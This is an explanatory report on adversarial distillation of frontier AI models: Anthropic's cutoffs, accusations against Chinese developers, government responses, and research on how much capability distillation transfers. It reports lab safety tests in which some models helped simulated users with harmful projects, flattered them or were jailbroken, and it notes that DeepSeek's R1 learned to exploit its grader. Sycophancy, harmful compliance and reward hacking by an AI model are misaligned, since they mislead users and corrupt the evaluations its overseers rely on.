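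Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, largely in simulated situations where they had the chance to misbehave. The reasoning model o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models on most measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful projects, including making drugs and planning attacks. All the models except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or go along with their mistaken beliefs.

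In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to prompt models to make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more mistakes.

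These tests are relevant to the safety case for cutting off a rival. GPT-4o complied with requests for help with harmful projects, which showed a weakness in its model-level safeguards and gave Anthropic some evidence that OpenAI's protections were uneven. But OpenAI's system-level safeguards, which were deliberately relaxed for the tests, might have stopped some of those answers from reaching a customer. Anthropic did not cite the findings as a reason for the cutoff. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the cutoff was unrelated to the joint work, and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude.

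A company can let a rival examine its model without letting the rival train on it, but this requires limits on purpose and volume, and some trust. A safety test may take thousands of prompts, some of which look just like attempts at misuse, and the tester keeps the answers. A rival could later train on those answers, and the model's owner might find it hard to prove that it had.

### The rule against Chinese ownership

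Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could get round this through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. In early September 2025 it stopped serving any organisation controlled by companies from a country where it did not sell Claude, wherever the organisation operated. The rule covers any business in which such companies own more than 50%, directly or through other firms.

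Anthropic justified the rule by saying that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if they operate abroad. It said those companies might use Claude to build applications for the Chinese military. They could also use it to advance their own AI development "through techniques like distillation" and compete globally with American and allied technology companies. Anthropic's stated reasons therefore included both distillation and an openly commercial worry about competition, which it presented as a matter of national security. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

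This cutoff had the best chance of any of preventing a copy without safeguards. By then Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 4, a more worrying model than the GPT-4 that ByteDance had used. Anthropic had released it in May 2025 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish their models' weights, so if one of them distilled a dangerous skill from Claude, that skill could spread with no way to withdraw it.

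The same rule could also limit a competitor's gains, since DeepSeek and Alibaba offer cheap alternatives to Claude. A developer that copied Claude's dangerous skills would probably copy its commercially useful ones too, so the same copying could cause both safety and commercial harm.

Ownership is still a crude test for either harm. A Chinese-owned shipping firm in Singapore loses access to Claude even if it has never trained a model, while a careless developer of open-weight models in a country where Anthropic does business can keep its account if it follows the terms. The rule also depends on customers identifying themselves honestly, and Anthropic later accused Chinese developers of opening accounts under false identities.

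Anthropic's cutoff affected companies that bought Claude openly. In November 2025, ByteDance's coding assistant Trae stopped offering Claude to its users outside China. ByteDance could still buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft.

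## What are Chinese developers accused of, and what is the evidence?

American AI companies and US agencies have accused eight Chinese developers of adversarial distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and StepFun. Outsiders can check some of the evidence, because Chinese researchers have published papers about training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The largest figures come from Anthropic and are based on records the public cannot see. The two sides also disagree about how much of China's recent progress came from distillation, which matters for the US policy of limiting China's supply of advanced chips.

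### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's outputs

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on maths and programming tests. DeepSeek had said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. A week after R1's release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips.

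OpenAI offered another explanation for R1, telling the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Bloomberg reported that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", made a similar accusation on television, as Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. None of them published the evidence.

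When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users could see that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of distillation, because the web already contained a lot of ChatGPT's writing. V3 could have picked up the name from web pages without DeepSeek ever querying OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek gave much the same explanation when *Nature* published its paper on R1 in September 2025. In material accompanying the paper, it said that V3's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. It denied deliberately adding such text in the last phase of pretraining. It also told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models.

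The paper gives this denial some support. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with a program checking its final answers. R1-Zero had no worked examples to imitate, but its score on an American maths competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had avoided OpenAI's outputs, but that other teams' attempts to reproduce the method had persuaded him it could work without them. So R1's quality is not in itself evidence of distillation. DeepSeek's staff could still have been collecting OpenAI's outputs for other purposes.

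In a memo to the House Select Committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on the capabilities of OpenAI and other frontier labs, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI also claimed in the memo that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and systematically collected outputs. This claim is more specific than the 2025 accusation because it concerns accounts that OpenAI links to particular employees.

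The memo also describes, in vaguer terms, Chinese companies and university laboratories using OpenAI's models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" to someone creating a competitor through distillation. OpenAI can see what customers ask but usually has to infer how they use the answers.

### What Chinese researchers have published

The best public evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models is in the developers' own papers. Reuters reviewed such papers, along with company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, in a report published by AsiaOne. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them.

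In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan asked GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem, and used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. Reuters also found workers who specialised in preparing training material for distillation, and companies developing software to automate the process.

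A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers short of computing power like distillation because they can use each expensive answer many times. But the Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers in 2024 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

These papers show that people at Alibaba trained models on OpenAI's outputs and said so publicly. They are not evidence of fraud, because the researchers could have bought access openly through Microsoft's Azure service. The work may still have broken OpenAI's terms, since Alibaba's Qwen models compete with OpenAI's. But the April 2025 paper concerns smaller Qwen models, so it is little evidence of how Alibaba trained its best ones.

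### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic alleges secret use on a much larger scale. In February 2026, it reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account. The shares in the table are based on the minimum figure Anthropic gave for each developer. "Agentic" work means tasks a model carries out over many steps, often with software tools.

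| Developer | Exchanges | Share of total | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Why Anthropic blamed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | Request data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer vision | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Agentic coding, use of tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

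DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. It may still have benefited, because a small number of well-chosen examples can improve a model. Some of its prompts asked Claude for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the answers to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

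The evidence against MiniMax is the most detailed. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could watch the campaign develop. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Outsiders can look up both companies' release dates, but they would need Anthropic's records to check the traffic against those dates.

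In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Either Alibaba sped up after 5 June or Anthropic later linked more accounts to it.

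The September document describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five. The totals cover different periods, so the table also shows a daily average, which assumes that Alibaba and Moonshot were active throughout the three months.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
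| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

In those two weeks of July, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. But an exchange is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot were passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Anthropic says Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training, but not how many. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, apparently used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected from Claude. It also targeted American models' hacking skills.

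Attribution is difficult too, because developers sometimes shared accounts. Anthropic found that some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It says it has "high confidence" in its attributions but gives no margin of error for the totals.

The customers whose requests went to Claude probably did not know that Claude was receiving them. The requests included surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu, sent by a user Anthropic thinks was linked to the Chinese army, and working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic must have examined the content of some requests, as well as the account data, to know this.

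Some of the conduct described in the September document is not distillation. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and research new model designs. This breaks Anthropic's competition clause, which Anthropic said OpenAI's use of Claude Code also broke in 2025, but it does not involve training a model on Claude's answers. It may explain how Anthropic can claim to know what happened to those answers afterwards, for example that Alibaba used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, which would have given Anthropic an unusually good view of a rival's work.

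SenseTime also bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so Anthropic's contract may not cover that material. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but offered no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations for training. That is plausible, but a company could also make money by selling Claude to people in China who cannot buy it directly.

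Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic listed domain names and a network address that other investigators could use to look into a network of deceptive dating apps. It published no such list for the distillation cases, though it says it shares technical indicators privately with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. This sharing makes it harder to treat each new accusation as independent confirmation. If OpenAI or a US agency names Moonshot after receiving Anthropic's data, it may be relying on some of the same evidence as Anthropic.

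### OpenAI's account of July 2026

OpenAI was more cautious about who was responsible for a campaign it disclosed on 30 September. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), published by CyberScoop, reports that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from 4,000 users that fitted a pattern of attempts to extract hidden reasoning. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

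OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether all the rest was connected. It described the activity as "consistent with adversarial distillation", which is weaker than saying that anyone trained a model on the results. OpenAI published no technical evidence against Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". This reason has some merit, because explaining how a distiller was caught helps others avoid detection. But without the evidence, the public cannot judge whether OpenAI named the right company.

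OpenAI's numbers are far smaller than Anthropic's, but OpenAI counted requests that matched one suspicious pattern over two days, while Anthropic counted all the exchanges it attributed to a developer over weeks or months. Google's main example, from February, was an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

### The American government's accusations

The White House took up the companies' complaint on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes a passage in which he accused them of "exploiting American expertise and innovation".

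Kratsios made both a commercial and a safety argument. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he said that the copies lacked the full capabilities of the originals but sold for less, and that distillation let their makers "deliberately strip security protocols". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued the copies' abilities might not hold up over time. Lawfare doubted that his plan would intimidate Chinese developers.

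The State Department then sent a cable warning of distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February.

In July the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's technology to build Kimi K3, a new open-weight model that Moonshot said outperformed every rival except Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions the day before, saying of foreign models that steal from American companies, "We have the ability to sanction them." One possible basis is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, which authorises sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets. To use it, the government would have to treat what Moonshot allegedly took as a trade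 secret.

The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint cybersecurity advisory. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

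For each company, the advisory lists American models, rough dates and the skills the developer supposedly took. It does not include the records behind these claims, and some details are hard to reconcile with public release dates. It says that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of that September. None of the Claude, Gemini or Grok models on the list existed when DeepSeek first released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but in that case the period they give is wrong.

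The section on Moonshot lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI published that model's weights under a licence that lets anyone modify and build on it. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June and Moonshot released K3 in mid-July, which would have left about five weeks to collect the data and train on it. This is possible for a late stage of post-training. But in its September account of Moonshot, Anthropic does not mention Fable, and says that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed in one ten-day period went to Opus, an older line of models.

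The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data, but many people misread it as the full cost of building V3.

These errors are a reason not to accept the advisory's details without further evidence, particularly its claim about what R1 learned from American models. The accusations could still be true. The agencies may have intelligence that they cannot publish, and Alibaba's own paper supports the general claim about Alibaba.

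### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. The ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress competition and monopolise computing power. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese companies.

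The ministry's main defence was that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. The advisory also accepts that the technique is legitimate, so that defence does not address the complaint about false accounts and broken terms of service. The ministry's position on the law is stronger, since no court has ruled on these cases.

It also accuses the United States of a double standard. In July the ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Some probably have, but often with permission. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use its outputs to train other models, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid rivals from distilling Claude. Chen and Li also report that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged the government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models, so sanctions would hurt some American businesses too.

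Chinese officials had taken a softer line in private at the July talks in Chengdu. They did not rule out action against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, an American official told Reuters.

Beijing encourages distillation as a technique. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports model training, fine-tuning and distillation. Reuters found that such documents promote distillation to spread AI across the economy and contain no instruction to distil American models. A factory could follow this advice by training a small model on the outputs of a Chinese model such as Qwen. The policy is therefore poor evidence that Beijing directed the campaigns Anthropic describes. The American agencies claimed only that the Chinese government was probably aware of them.

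### Distillation and chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Training a frontier model takes a huge amount of computation, so a shortage of good chips should slow Chinese developers down. Distillation weakens this effect because an American company has already trained the teacher model, and American chips generate its answers. The Chinese developer needs only enough computing power to train its own student model on those answers.

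By a rough estimate, training on the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would take a small fraction of the computation used to train a large model from scratch. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If Alibaba had kept all 151 million exchanges, at an average of 2,000 tokens each, they would come to about 300 billion tokens. For a model of V3's size, training on them once would take about 2% of the computation of V3's initial training, or about 10% if the exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens. Alibaba would still need to start with a strong model, and reinforcement learning can add a great deal of computation.

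Anthropic supports the export controls and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. It says that China's rapid progress, which people take as a sign that the controls have failed, depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It adds that distilling on such a scale requires advanced chips. Developers need those chips more for training the student model than for collecting the answers, which mostly uses the chips that run Claude.

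The argument depends on how much of China's progress came from distillation. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. To settle this, researchers would need to compare a model such as Kimi K3 with a version trained the same way but without outputs from American models, because counting exchanges doesn't show how much distillation contributed. Only Moonshot could run that experiment properly.

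CNAS is more worried about the future. It argues that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil gives them lasting gains, at a time when AI may be about to speed up AI research. It cites as an example MiniMax's claim that M2.7 was the company's first model to help with its own training. If CNAS is right, even a few months' advantage from distillation could grow.

OpenAI has reached a similar policy conclusion. On 20 November 2026 it published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which has a section on national security. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI is asking Congress for legislation and tighter export controls. Four days earlier, the US government had announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips.

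Tighter chip controls could also encourage more distillation. A Chinese developer with fewer chips gains more from answers produced on someone else's, and Reuters describes distillation as partly a way to offset the American restrictions. Restricting foreign access to the models would address the problem more directly, but it would also shut out foreign customers who have never distilled anything. According to Chen and Li, the US government has tried this at least once, when it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

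## How much capability can a rival gain from another model's outputs?

A rival that already has a strong model can gain a lot in a narrow skill such as competition maths, sometimes by training on only a thousand of another model's answers. The gain in overall capability is smaller and harder to measure. The best evidence comes from published experiments in which researchers chose the model to train and tested it before and after training. Estimates of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers are based on far less evidence.

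### From copying style to learning to reason

In early 2023, several teams reported that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

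But the student models did not improve on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general academic subjects, and they got worse on some. When asked how two training methods differ, one student copied ChatGPT's layout, including the closing summary, but got the content completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors.

The same paper shows that distillation already worked in 2023 if the target was narrow. When the researchers trained a student on 6,000 questions and answers about the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, its accuracy on such questions quickly approached ChatGPT's. Starting with a larger student also helped much more than adding more of ChatGPT's text.

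By 2025 the student models were much stronger, and some teacher models wrote out their reasoning. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,000 questions, mostly in maths and science, and had a Gemini model answer them with full reasoning traces. They kept 1,000 that were hard, varied and well formatted, and used them to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The student's score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50%. The score reached 56.7% when the researchers also made the model continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. The Gemini teacher scored 60%.

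Only about 54% of the teacher's 1,000 answers were correct. The student evidently learned something about how to work through a problem even from failed attempts. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that it had already learned to reason during pretraining, and that the examples only activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiment, treats this explanation as a finding. The result fits the explanation but does not prove it.

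DeepSeek ran a much larger experiment with its own R1 model as the teacher. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes training six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. For comparison, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher. The table compares these results with those of Muennighoff and colleagues. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions.

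| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, plus 1,000 Gemini traces | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| *R1 itself, for comparison* | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

The comparison is rough because DeepSeek started from the raw pretrained model, not the instruction-tuned one, and averaged 64 attempts at each AIME question. The AIME set also has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Still, a student trained on a thousand of another model's traces scored about as well as one trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and a student trained on 800,000 examples scored much higher. DeepSeek expected that adding reinforcement learning after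 distillation would have raised the scores further.

A rival that sees only a model's text seems to be at little disadvantage. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of extracting maths ability from a Qwen3 model. Training on the teacher's generated text recovered 96% of what the paper calls its "private capability". Training on the teacher's full set of scores for every possible next token recovered only 56%, although the student matched those scores almost perfectly. That student learned from the scores on the prompts, so it probably missed the worked solutions in the generated text.

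### Why counting exchanges is a poor measure

In *O1 Replication Journey*, the Shanghai researchers Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained an Alibaba model on 10,750 examples derived from o1's answers. All the examples came from maths problems, yet the model also improved at open-ended conversation, where its score on one test rose from 77.2 to 87.2. Its score stayed at about 10% on short factual questions and fell from 69% to 63% on a Chinese test of facts. This is close to the 2023 result, since the model learned a way of answering but no new facts.

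In a separate experiment, the same team trained a specialised maths model on tens of thousands of distilled examples. It solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, one more than OpenAI's o1-preview. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the student did not beat its teacher, o1-mini, which solved 21.

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which is 14 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project and 150 times the number that Muennighoff and colleagues used. But in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert called 150,000 samples barely enough for a substantial experiment and expected the effect on DeepSeek's next model to be "negligible".

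Both could be right, because the two student models started with different reasoning abilities. The Qwen model in the 2025 experiment had never learned to reason at length, so a thousand examples made a large difference. DeepSeek already had R1 and had generated hundreds of thousands of reasoning examples with its own models. General traces from Claude would have improved its models little, though examples of a skill they lacked could still have been valuable.

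How much a rival gains also depends on which exchanges it keeps, not only on how many it collects. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on all 59,000 examples instead of the best 1,000, it answered only one more AIME question correctly, and training took more than 50 times as much computing power. A model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples scored 36.7%, compared with 50% for the selected 1,000. A rival that knows what to ask for may therefore gain more from 10,000 exchanges than a careless one would from a million.

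The length of each exchange also matters. Lambert assumed that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges averaged 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, for a total of 150 billion to 400 billion. He thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training if the developers could use it. Whether they could is uncertain, because researchers have often found that a particular teacher model's outputs make a student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Developers also use many tokens to have a model clean up data they already own, so a long series of exchanges may yield only a few training examples.

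### What a rival still has to build

A distiller first needs a pretrained model. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, while the 800,000 examples it used to distill R1 contained about 4.3 billion, or one for every 3,400 pretraining tokens. The smaller set was enough to change how a model approached problems, but it could not have replaced the pretraining that teaches a model languages, facts and code. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot still had to find the chips and data to pretrain a model of that size, whatever it took from Claude.

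Reinforcement learning needs computing power too. The student has to learn from its own attempts, so the developer cannot use attempts written by Claude instead. Lambert says generating these attempts uses most of the computing power.

DeepSeek's figures for R1 allow a rough estimate of what it might have saved by using another model's reasoning traces. It first trained the experimental R1-Zero, then used it to write reasoning examples for the start of R1's training. R1-Zero took 101,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours used for the whole project after pretraining. With enough good traces from o1, DeepSeek might have skipped R1-Zero, saving about $202,000 at the rental price it assumed, compared with $5.6 million for the final training run of V3. Traces could also have helped it avoid many failed experiments, which these figures exclude, and that may be the larger benefit.

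The student model also needs an environment to train in. For a coding model, this might be a copy of a faulty program with tests that show whether a repair works. DeepSeek assembled 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming problems and 8,000 real software bugs, among other tasks. The software engineering tests took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on those tasks, and more answers from another company's model would not have made the tests faster. R1 solved 49% of the problems on a standard test of software repair, compared with 42% for V3.

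A teacher model can help with some of this work. Anthropic says that distillers have used Claude to write tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and that Alibaba and SenseTime also used it for help with their training software. A developer still needs staff who can use that help.

### Stronger students and better graders

DeepSeek's distilled models show how much depends on the student. All of them learned from the same 800,000 examples:

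| Student | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% |

The larger Qwen models kept far more of R1's ability. Size was not the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had specialised in maths, beat a slightly larger Llama model on the AIME. If reasoning traces mostly activate what a student model has already partly learned, a larger model would gain more because it knows more. It can also follow longer arguments without losing track. When DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on two small models early in the project, their answers grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate.

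A weak student model may still depend more on its teacher than a strong one does. An earlier 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model reached 22% on the AIME through reinforcement learning alone, while the distilled one in the table reached 55.5%. So distillation gives a small developer abilities it could hardly get otherwise, but the most capable copies will come from companies already close to the frontier.

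Those companies may gain as much from a teacher model's grades as from its answers. A program can check maths, but tasks such as writing lack a reliable grader, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes as a serious obstacle. DeepSeek built its own grader for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers that its V3 model had ranked.

DeepSeek used this grader only in R1's final stage of training, which also included maths and code problems. In that stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers general requests, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME score hardly changed. The AlpacaEval gain looks somewhat inflated, because another model scores that test and may give high marks to the same kinds of answers as the grader. But the gain suggests that a good grader can improve a model where checking answers by program cannot.

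A model can also learn to exploit its grader. DeepSeek found that training R1 with the grader for too long raised its scores without improving its answers, so the company used the grader for only the last 400 steps. A stronger grader, such as Claude, would probably be harder to exploit.

This makes the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek harder to dismiss, since some of them were requests for Claude to give grades. DeepSeek's first stage of reinforcement learning on R1 used 512 attempts per step. If all 150,000 exchanges had been grades, they would have covered about 290 such steps, not far short of the 400 for which DeepSeek used its own grader. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude directly in a training run, because the requests came from so many scattered accounts. DeepSeek could instead have trained its own grader on Claude's grades and then run it as often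 as it liked.

A student that practises against a grader can also find better answers than its teacher would have written, and one with several teachers can learn from the best of each. This weakens the idea that a student can never surpass its teacher. Huang and colleagues warned of such a ceiling, and the White House made a similar claim in its April memorandum. The ceiling is a reasonable expectation for a student that only imitates one teacher.

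A distilled model can sometimes outperform the model it learned from. Lambert says Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to Anthropic distilling Opus well. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, says the White House's claim held until a few months earlier, but cites the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, though Moonshot chose the tests.

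### How much of China's progress came from distillation?

An American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, and two people called it one factor among several, but none of them gave figures. AsiaOne adds that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

It is unclear how much the gap has narrowed. On a capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In a related Epoch AI comparison, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. That is at the short end of the earlier range, but the two comparisons cover different sets of models. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between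 the two countries may be widening.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the most careful independent estimate of distillation's effect. It examines whether developers with about a tenth of a frontier lab's computing power could make up the difference in some other way. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch doubts that smaller developers invent better methods than their richer rivals. Smaller developers can copy methods, but so can their rivals, since American companies read Chinese papers too.

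Distillation looked more promising. Judging by the Qwen models trained on R1's outputs, it could save several times the pretraining computation on GPQA Diamond and far more on maths tests. Epoch distrusts savings that vary so much between tests, so it looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, beat other open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it can explain at most a sixfold saving. On many tests, OpenAI's small models are also only slightly worse than the large models they are based on, though some are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

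From this, Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computation a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. This estimate is compatible with both sides of the dispute. A threefold saving would reduce a tenfold disadvantage in computation to a little over threefold, and a fivefold saving would reduce it to twofold. Distillation could therefore be the largest single reason that a developer keeps up, even if the developer still needs better engineering or more chips to close the remaining gap. The real advantage is probably smaller, because American companies also save computation by distilling their own models.

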